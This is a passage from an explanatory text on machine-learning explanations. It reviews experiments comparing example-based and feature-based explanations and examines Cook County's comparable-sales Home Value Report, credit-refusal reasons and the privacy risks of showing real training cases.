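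The second part of the experiment supports this interpretation. Participants guessed the model's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the model was wrong and both examples showed the species it suggested, people who saw examples guessed its suggestion about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighting. So the examples made clear what the model had suggested, but not whether it was right.

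Casolin and colleagues point to a similar result from Morrison and colleagues, who also used birds. In that study, experts were particularly likely to accept a wrong suggestion if the examples matched it. Expertise in birds may not help much when the examples shown are real but one-sided.

### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest conflict with Chen and colleagues comes from a much larger study, *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021). In it, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each participant judged 32 cases, before and after seeing the model's prediction. The five conditions were no explanation, the features most important to the model overall, each feature's contribution to the individual prediction, nearest neighbours, and counterfactuals.

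According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of Wang and Yin's experiment, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, and examples did not. This experiment's larger sample favours its result over the one from 26 people, but the two experiments tested different kinds of examples. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, and always showed one from each class. Participants could therefore never see the model fail on a similar case, which was the most useful information in the smaller study. Because each class had to be represented, some examples may also not have been very similar to the new case.

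The type of data alone cannot explain the conflict. The income and reoffending tasks both use a table of personal facts, yet their results are opposite. Chen and colleagues also found much the same pattern for tables and text. The type of data may still matter, since people can compare two birds at a glance but have to compare two rows of numbers item by item.

Participants' knowledge probably matters too. In a pilot for Wang and Yin's study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. An extended version with three experiments, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that on tasks where people had little expertise, many explanations did not improve their understanding of the model, make them more aware of its uncertainty, or help them match their trust to its reliability. Feature contributions did best on the more familiar task,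 which makes sense because people need to know roughly how much a feature should matter before they can object to its score.

Using examples requires different knowledge from using feature scores. A person can make use of a model's visible mistakes just by noticing that its predictions differ from the true answers. Chen and colleagues therefore expected examples to help the least knowledgeable participants most. Among the five participants who did worst alone, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Following the model every time would have given them 62.5%.

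People's knowledge of the subject doesn't fully explain the disagreement between these experiments either, because most people have some idea of both incomes and crime. What the examples show seems to explain more of it. The experiments differed in task, participants and choice of examples all at once, so a more direct test would give two groups the same neighbours and show only one group the true answers and the model's errors.

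Two experiments on financial decisions add to the doubts about both kinds of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 288 people each decide eight loan applications with no model, with a model's prediction alone, or with a prediction and examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Feature scores did not make people more accurate than the other forms of help. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and led people to follow the model more when it was right.

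Cau and Spano describe the other experiment, an earlier study of share trading by Cau and colleagues. When the model was wrong but reported high confidence, people followed it more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature scores or rules. This fits the bird results. A confident prediction backed by similar past cases is hard to dispute, and people have no reason to doubt it if the display hides the model's past errors.

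### Typical examples for people without expertise

If near neighbours can make a wrong prediction look plausible, other examples might make the mistake easier to see. Ford and Keane (2025) tested this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The 98 participants were all native English speakers and were not expected to know the script. They saw each digit with three examples of the digit the network had predicted, and judged whether the prediction was right. The network was wrong on half of the 36 test images.

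One group saw the three nearest neighbours within the predicted class, by the network's measure of similarity. The other group saw examples chosen for being typical. For each digit, the method works as follows:

1. Find the patches of the image that matter most to the network's predictions for that digit.
2. Build a standard version of the digit from the median brightness of each pixel across all its training images.
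3. Pick the three training images that differ least from the standard version in the important patches.

Suppose a network misclassifies a badly written 2 as a 7. The nearest neighbours among the 7s will tend to be badly written 7s that look like this 2, so the prediction seems reasonable. Showing three ordinary 7s instead makes it much easier to see that something is wrong.

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
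|---|---|---|
| Rating of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Mistaken judgments | 21% | 17% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Higher ratings mean that participants thought the prediction was more likely to be right. Typical examples made participants more suspicious of wrong predictions without making them doubt right ones, and also saved time, though the improvement was modest. The experiment did not test feature scores or include a group that saw no explanation, so it shows only that one choice of examples worked better than another.

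Typical examples explain the prediction less faithfully than the neighbours do. The formula that ranks them compares each training image with the standard digit, and the new image affects the ranking only through its predicted class. People can use typical examples to check an answer, much as they would look up a letter in an alphabet chart. In a k-NN model they would not be the cases that produced the prediction, so a display should not present them that way.

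### Adjusting comparable cases step by step

Even a good example usually differs from the new case, and the reader has to guess how much the differences matter. Property valuers adjust the price of each comparable sale to account for such differences. They raise the price if the comparable is smaller than the house for sale, and lower it if the comparable is in better condition. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to explain a model's predictions.

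The simplest version estimates the value per unit of each feature near the comparable and multiplies it by the difference between the two houses. This is inaccurate when the value per unit changes between them. Suppose a model values extra floor area at 2 thousand per square metre up to 100 square metres and at 1 thousand beyond that. The comparable has 80 square metres and sold for 160 thousand, and the new house has 130 square metres. Using the rate near the comparable for all 50 extra square metres gives a price of 260 thousand. Using the model's rate for each part adds 40 thousand for the first 20 square metres and 30 thousand for the other 30, which gives 230 thousand.

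Zhang and colleagues' method, trace adjustment, follows the model's predicted price through a series of imaginary houses, starting with the comparable and ending with a house that has all the features of the new one. In one example, reducing the floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800, and improving the condition by one grade then adds $2,800. The method adjusts the remaining features in the same way.

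Many routes lead from one house to another, so the method searches for one that is close to the model's predictions and easy to read. It penalises steps that change many features, features that change more than once, prices or features that reverse direction, and steps of very uneven size. These aims can conflict, because a route with fewer changes is easier to read but may follow the model less closely.

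In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries with between one and four comparables. They did so in one of four conditions:

| Condition | How the display estimated the new value |
|---|---|
| Comparables only | average of their values, with more weight on similar ones |
| Linear regression | straight-line formula fitted to the comparables |
| Linear adjustments | each comparable adjusted at fixed rates, then averaged |
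| Trace adjustments | each comparable adjusted step by step, then averaged |

Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Zhang and colleagues took the middle of the range as the estimate and its width as a sign of confidence. With trace adjustments, the estimates were significantly closer to the true values than in the other three conditions, and the ranges were narrower. Trace adjustments also did better on a third measure, in which narrow ranges score well only if they are centred near the true value, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. Participants in the other three conditions did about equally well, so fixed-rate adjustments brought no clear benefit over unadjusted comparables.

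Errors also fell when participants had two comparables instead of one, but rose again between three and four. This suggests keeping the list very short, at least when each case comes with a table of features and adjustments.

It is less clear that people understood the model better. The display showed an estimate of the new value in every condition, and in tests without participants the estimate from trace adjustments was the most accurate, so people could have improved just by copying a better number. In an earlier trial with 25 students, one participant described checking whether the adjustments went in sensible directions and then following the displayed price. The main experiment had no group that saw only the model's prediction, which would have helped to separate understanding from copying. A faithful trace also passes on the model's mistakes about what each feature is worth, but the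 experiment provides little evidence about overreliance because it didn't report results separately for cases where the model was badly wrong.

The students' comments show how people use comparables. Some looked only at the nearest one or two. Others checked the model's past errors, much as Chen and colleagues' participants did. One student saw that the model had underestimated all the comparables and raised the new estimate to compensate. This worked only when the errors were all in the same direction, and another student found a mix of high and low errors hard to use. Several called the step-by-step table overwhelming, though students generally kept the steps hidden and liked being able to open them.

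Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who found adjusted comparables familiar and liked changing one feature at a time. One objected that the imaginary houses have no market price, so building each step on the last adds uncertainty. Another said a very large adjustment is a sign that the comparable isn't similar enough.

Trace adjustment combines the two kinds of explanation by starting from a real sale and giving the effect of a feature at each step. The combined display in the bird experiment brought no such benefit, perhaps because highlighting the examples mostly repeated what the photographs already showed. An adjustment tells the reader how much a difference in a feature is worth, which the example alone does not show.

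### Heat maps, similar images and prototypes

In other experiments with images, feature-based explanations also had little advantage. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods*, asked 320 non-experts and 11 experts to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs. Heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction, helped no more than the nearest training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the network alone.

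Casolin and colleagues mention two further comparisons of examples and feature contributions. In an image task, Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice, but found no significant effect of feature contributions. In a clinical setting, Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation in how often people accepted a recommendation.

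Similar images can also be a poor way to communicate a prediction. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked doctors and other raters to diagnose photographs of skin lesions. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when raters saw a neural network's probability for each possible diagnosis. Similar images with known diagnoses brought no such improvement. Raters can read the network's prediction directly from the probabilities, but they have to infer it from similar images. The least experienced raters gained most from good advice, but faulty advice misled raters at every level, including experts.

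This result is sometimes more useful for guiding design than for judging the value of examples. The similar images replaced the probabilities, and the experiment included no feature scores for comparison. A doctor could reasonably want both the probabilities and the images.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps and prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Participants tended to trust predictions that came with explanations even when the predictions were wrong. Their judgements of which parts looked similar also often differed from the networks' judgements, which supports the earlier doubts about what such a match means to a person.

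Chen and colleagues note that prototypes still led to less overreliance than feature-based explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the new photograph, which may have made them look more carefully than an ordinary user would. If so, part of the reduction in overreliance came from the rating task.

### Opinions, effort and overall effects

Asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Of Chen and colleagues' 26 participants, 11 preferred feature scores, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores did better with examples. Ford and Keane's typical examples and Zhang and colleagues' adjustments both improved people's answers, but people did not rate either as clearly more helpful.

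In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) also found that participants' opinions did not predict how well they made decisions. Results from artificial tasks, such as guessing what the model will say, did not predict performance on real decisions either. The bird experiment illustrates this, since examples helped people guess the model's wrong answers but not reject them.

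The effort of checking also affects overreliance. Casolin and colleagues describe five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance was rewarded. Two houses with six features each may be easy enough to understand, but fifty neighbours would not be. Think-aloud experiments such as Chen and colleagues' may also make examples look more helpful than they are, because participants who have to talk through their reasoning can't easily skip the explanation.

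Broader reviews give little reason to expect any kind of explanation to prevent overreliance by default. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples and rules often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones. It also cites a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

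Nitsche, Kühl, Vössing and colleagues combined such experiments in an early meta-analysis of decision performance. On average, people made better decisions with help from a model that gave explanations than without help, but the explanations added no detectable benefit over the model's prediction alone. Because this result averages over many kinds of explanation, it doesn't rule out a benefit from well-chosen examples. It does mean that an experiment needs a group that sees only the prediction, which the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Ford and Keane, and Zhang and colleagues all lacked.

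Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers are trying language models in place of participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models versions of five earlier human experiments, including Chen and colleagues' income task. They checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as people's did. The models tended to agree with people, but not always reliably. On a task about improving a medical classifier, the agreement was clearly above chance for only five of the 14.

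Kenny and colleagues note that the order can easily change when the differences between explanations are small, as they often are between examples and feature scores. The models' training data may also have included the published experiments. Simulations could help researchers choose which displays to test on people, but they can't yet settle a disagreement like the one Chen and colleagues have with Wang and Yin.

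### The missing tests of k-NN and trees

Hardly any of these experiments tested a model that predicts from the examples shown to participants. Chen and colleagues used a forest to make the predictions, but chose the nearest cases by Euclidean distance as examples, rather than the cases with the most weight in the forest. The bird and digit experiments showed examples alongside predictions from neural networks. Participants saw cases that resembled the new one but may have had little to do with the prediction.

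The difference matters because a k-NN prediction always agrees with its neighbours overall. The example can never contradict the prediction when k = 1, and at most one neighbour can when k = 3 and there are two possible answers. Users would therefore never see two neighbours whose true answers both contradict the prediction, which was a valuable warning in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Users of k-NN might be more like the participants in the bird experiment, who usually saw examples that agreed with the model even when it was wrong.

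We could restore the warning by showing how well k-NN predicts the neighbours' own prices. We leave each neighbour out of the records and predict its price from the three nearest remaining houses. These are the results for the 84-square-metre house from the first section, with prices in thousands.

| Neighbour | Actual price | Prediction without it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 120 | 167 | +47 |
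| 70 m² | 140 | 160 | +20 |
| 100 m² | 260 | 240 | −20 |

The method overestimates both of the smaller neighbours and underestimates the larger one. A buyer who thinks the new house belongs with the smaller ones would have reason to think the prediction of 173 thousand is too high. These errors are easy to compute, but none of the experiments tested whether people use them well with k-NN.

Trees would allow a fairer comparison between example-based and feature-based explanations. LIME's scores only approximate the model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the harm from feature scores in their experiment may come from inaccurate scores. With a single tree, one group could see the path of questions and another the cases in the leaf, and both explanations would be faithful to the same prediction. A third group would see only the prediction. The tree would need small leaves so that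 the second group could read all the cases.

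## Cases and reasons in property tax, credit and privacy

Homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, have more at stake than most participants in experiments with explanations, because they pay property tax on a value that starts as a model's estimate. Since September 2025, they have been able to look up the five past sales that the county's assessor lists as most significant for that estimate.

### The assessor's model

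Cook County, which includes Chicago, has 1.9 million parcels of property. In the slides *Measuring Impact*, Jardine, the Chief Data Officer of the county assessor's office, describes assessments as zero-sum because the neighbours pay too much if the office undervalues one home.

The office once fitted a separate linear regression for each township. Since 2021 it has used LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, to fit one model for the whole county. According to the model's documentation, *model-res-avm* (2023), the office trains it on about 400,000 sales from nine years, with 100 features each, and then uses it to value about 1.1 million homes. LightGBM consistently beat the alternatives in the office's accuracy tests, and the office decided that accuracy mattered more than having a linear model that was easy to interpret.

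Owners, however, want to know which comparable sales the office used. According to the documentation, it used none, because the model finds patterns in all the sales and never lists properties similar to a given home. This accurately describes the calculation, in which each sale affects the estimates through the leaves it falls in. A list of comparables exists only if somebody constructs one.

### Why feature scores confused owners

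The office could already explain its estimates by feature, since it computes SHAP values for every home. Jardine's slides show some of them for one home:

| Feature | Recorded value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Day of sale | 3288 | +$40,340 |
| Elementary school district | 610046 | +$26,172 |
| Year built | 1915 | −$10,213 |
| Neighbourhood | 71250 | −$27,845 |
| Building size | 1,197 square feet | −$49,459 |

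Jardine calls these values confusing because readers have to understand the baseline, which is normally the model's average prediction, and few owners know what the baseline home is like. The minus $49,459 in the last row means that the building's size lowers the estimate by that amount relative to the baseline, not that the building has a negative value.

The first row, the largest positive contribution in the table, comes from the sale date. Most homes on the tax roll haven't just been sold, so the office gives every home an imaginary sale date of 1 January in the assessment year. The date is the same for every home assessed that year. Its contribution presumably reflects the general rise in prices, and an owner can neither check it against the house nor dispute it.

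### Finding comparables in the leaves

The Cook County Assessor's Office instead looks for sales that end up in the same leaves as the home. It explains the method with a small model trained on house sales in Ames, Iowa, using a house built in 1997 as the target.

A single tree predicts a value of $184,306 for the target. The tree is too simple to separate very different houses, so the target's leaf includes one built in 1959 and another built in 2008, and lots in the leaf range from under 8,000 to over 19,000 square feet. The office says any appraiser would probably dismiss these comparables.

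The second tree separates the target from the 2008 house, adding $3,322 to the target's value and $10,207 to the 2008 house's. With ten trees, no sale shares every leaf with the target, so the office ranks sales by the percentage of leaves they share with it.

| House | Year built | Living area (sq ft) | Sale price | Leaves shared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1997 | 1,629 | $189,900 | |
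| 3 | 1998 | 1,604 | $195,500 | 6 of 10 |
| 62 | 1998 | 1,661 | $224,900 | 6 of 10 |
| 70 | 1994 | 1,652 | $203,135 | 5 of 10 |
| 84 | 1993 | 1,571 | $178,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 48 | 1959 | 1,675 | $173,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 55 | 2008 | 1,694 | $245,350 | 1 of 10 |

The two best matches are close to the target in age and size. As in a forest, features that help to predict prices have more effect on which houses count as similar. The office uses this to explain the low score of the 2008 house, which resembles the target in most respects but not in age.

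The example seems to contain a mistake. The office also lists the amount that each tree adds for each house, and these amounts don't fit the number of shared leaves. House 3 gets the same amount as the target in nine trees, not six. The 2008 house matches in four trees instead of one, and the 1959 house in five instead of two. Different leaves can have equal values by coincidence, but this is unlikely to happen so often. With counts based on these amounts, House 3 would still come first and no sale would match in all ten trees, so the method still works. But the explanation for the 2008 house fails, because a house 38 years older than the target would score higher than one 11 years newer.

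*LeafSim* (Chizzali, 2022) applied the same idea to a public dataset of about 100,000 used cars, using the example of a dealer who needs to set a price. This was a demonstration, and no real dealers are known to have used it. For a common BMW, the 50 most similar cars shared about 80% of their leaves with it on average. For an electric car, of which the data contained very few, even the best matches shared less than half, and they differed in brand, model and fuel. The model's error rate was about three times as high for electric cars as for any other fuel type. A low similarity score for even the best match could therefore warn the user not to rely on the prediction.

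### The office's own check

Jardine reports an internal analysis of 113,000 comparables from the county's model. They correlated at 0.98 with the predicted value of the home they were meant to explain. The median distance between a comparable and the home was 1,501 feet (about 460 metres). At that distance, many owners would know the streets and perhaps the houses.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. The model adds up leaf values, so two homes that share most of their leaves will usually get similar predictions. Prices in the county also vary widely, with over 90% of homes selling for between $50,000 and $2.5 million, so any method that reliably distinguished cheap areas from expensive ones would produce a high correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.98, individual differences can be large. If home values had a standard deviation of $300,000, a comparable's value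 would typically differ from a straight-line fit by about $60,000.

The check shows that the method finds sensible comparables, which a single tree failed to do, but it doesn't test whether those sales produced the estimate.

### The public report

The office released its Home Value Report on 4 September 2025, with the announcement *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025). An owner enters a property number and gets the top five sales, the data the model used about the home, and an interactive map. The office had already published the model's code, but reading it requires knowing programming and machine learning. The report first covered Chicago and the northern suburbs, and the office added the southern and western suburbs with their 2026 reassessment.

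According to the announcement, the report also shows owners which characteristics contributed most to the estimate.

The report explains only the model's estimate, which may differ from the value on the owner's tax notice. The office rounds the model's values and averages those of nearly identical townhouses in the same complex. Its analysts then review the results neighbourhood by neighbourhood and correct individual homes, as *How Residential Property Is Valued* describes. If an analyst raised a home from $300,000 to $330,000, the five sales would still explain the $300,000 estimate. A disclaimer in the *Home Value Report* mentions these reviews and states that the report is for educational purposes and is not the tool the office uses to review appeals.

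The listed sales can still help an owner find something the model missed. The office cannot see inside homes and has no usable data on their condition, so the model cannot distinguish a renovated house from a run-down one of the same size and age. SHAP values cannot show this difference either, because they cover only the features in the model. But someone who lives nearby may remember that one of the listed houses had a new kitchen when it sold.

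Owners have to work out for themselves what such a difference is worth. Houses 3 and 62 in the Ames example have the same score, yet their prices differ by almost $30,000. Adjustments like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would help.

### Similar sales and influential sales

When the report came out, Fritz Kaegi, then the assessor, said that it made the way the model valued a home easy to understand. Jardine's slides also present the comparables as showing how the model predicted the value. This goes too far, because the percentage of shared leaves measures similarity, not a sale's weight in the prediction.

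In the earlier example with houses A, B, C and D, the exact weights for house A's prediction were ¾ for A itself, ¼ for B, ¼ for C and −¼ for D. House A shares one of its two leaves with B, the other with C, and neither with D, so the leaf-sharing scores are 50% each for B and C, and 0% for D. The report would put D last, although D's price affects the prediction as much as B's.

The score also doesn't account for leaf size. Sharing a leaf adds the same amount to the score whether the leaf holds 10 sales or 1,000, although each sale has a hundred times as much weight in the smaller leaf's average. The score gives every tree equal weight, too. In the Ames example, the first tree supplies $184,306 of the target's value and the tenth supplies $605, but each counts for a tenth of the score. Chizzali acknowledges that equal weights may not be the most faithful choice.

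The office has tried several ways of weighting the trees. One version looks at how each tree changed the model's error on the past sale. Suppose a house sold for $200,000 and the model's running prediction for it was $170,000. Three more trees take this to $190,000, then $185,000, then $195,000. The first of them reduced the error by $20,000, the second increased it by $5,000 and the third reduced it by $10,000. If the home being valued shares the second and third leaves with this house, its score depends on the version:

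| How the trees count | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reduction in error | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 33% |
| Equally, ignoring trees that increased the error | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Equally, all trees | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 67% |

The public report has used a version that ignores trees that increased the error. *Switch to using fully unweighted significant sales algorithm*, by the office's data scientist Jean Cochrane (jeancochrane on GitHub), proposed replacing it with equal weights for all trees, which seemed to perform better in a run from October 2025. In February 2026, *Implement configurable options for comps algorithm methodology* (wagnerlmichael, 2026) added code for four versions. A configuration file selects one of them, so the code alone doesn't show which version the public report now uses.

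Changing the version can change the five sales without changing the model or the estimated value, so the list does not report what the model computed. The code's author noted that all four versions produced comparables that passed "the eyeball test". That is a reasonable test of whether the sales look similar to the home, but sales can influence the estimate without looking similar, as house D shows.

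An owner who finds a mistake in one of the five sales therefore can't tell how correcting it would change the estimate. The five could account for half of the estimate or for a hundredth of it. Exact case weights would show how much each sale contributes, if the office's training settings meet the conditions for them, though the list might then include puzzling sales with negative weights. A more modest solution would be to describe the five as the sales that the model groups most often with the home. The office's repository for the report, *HomeVal* (2024), still describes the reports as experimental.

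### Reasons for refusing credit

People expect a house valuation to include comparable sales, but someone refused a loan usually wants to know what was wrong with the application. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, either with the decision or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

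A list of past borrowers doesn't meet this requirement. It might show that four of the five most similar borrowers defaulted, which the applicant can't change, but it wouldn't show whether the applicant's problem was income, debt or a short credit history.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to choose the reasons for denying credit when a lender adds up points for each factor. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another is to make the same comparison with all applicants. The two methods disagree in the following invented example.

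| | Income | Existing debts |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 30 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 10 | 25 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 20 |

The main reason is debt under the first method and income under the second. So credit reasons, like SHAP values, depend on a baseline, which the applicant never sees. The notice is easier to read than Jardine's table, partly because it leaves out the amounts and the baseline.

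A tree fits these rules better than k-NN because its path of questions provides reasons directly, once someone removes the redundant questions. A lender using k-NN would have to derive feature scores from the distances.

European law also favours explanations based on features. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

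The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A plausible list of similar customers would not meet this requirement if the model had not used those customers in that way. Even a faithful list would raise a second problem, because it consists of other people's data. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold such data, or trade secrets, must submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

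### The privacy cost of showing real cases

The five sales in a Home Value Report reveal little new information, since anyone can download the data the office uses to train its model. But an explanation that showed real loan or medical cases would give one person's private record to another. Removing the names may not help if the record is unusual, since a rare combination of age, occupation and debts can identify someone.

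A curious user could also collect the records systematically. In the example with six house sales, asking 3-NN to explain its predictions for houses of 50 and 120 square metres would reveal all six sales. A larger database would take more questions, but each answer can reveal new cases and help the user choose the next question.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested such attacks in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2019). They studied explanations by feature and explanations that name influential training cases. An attacker could use the second kind to reconstruct significant parts of the training data. Minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than the majority.

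Feature-based explanations also put privacy at risk because they allowed membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This alone can harm the person if, for example, everyone in the data had the same disease. An attacker who saw only these explanations did about as well as the best existing attacks that used the model's predictions. But revealing that a known record was in the data is a smaller loss of privacy than revealing records the attacker had never seen.

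A lender or hospital could show artificial cases instead of real ones, such as the average of twenty similar patients. With a tree, it could report the number of cases in a leaf and their average outcome. Either would protect individuals better if the groups are large enough, but users could no longer look up a real case and find an error in it.

### What deployment leaves open

Cook County has shown that a public office can produce lists of comparable sales for a very large number of homes. The office's check of 113,000 comparables doesn't show whether the lists help owners, because it tested only the sales.

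Counting appeals before and after the launch wouldn't isolate the report's effect on them. Homeowners also faced late and unusually high tax bills in late 2025, according to WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026), and these could easily have changed the number of appeals. The report's gradual expansion doesn't allow a clean comparison either, because the city and the suburbs have different housing and the office reassesses them in different years.

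A drop in appeals would also be hard to interpret. Owners might have understood that their values were right, or they might have accepted wrong values because the five sales they saw looked plausible. The experiments with bird photographs make the second possibility a real concern.

A better test would randomly assign owners in the same neighbourhoods to see the estimate alone, the estimate with five sales, or the estimate with feature scores. The office could compare how often each group appealed against values that were too high and accepted values that were about right. The prices of homes sold soon after the valuation date would be a reasonable check on which values were too high and which were about right. Pat Hynes, who won the November 2026 election to succeed Kaegi, would decide whether to run this test. When asked about transparency, Hynes talked about training staff to resolve owners'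 questions the first time they call. Owners who receive that help could form a fourth group.
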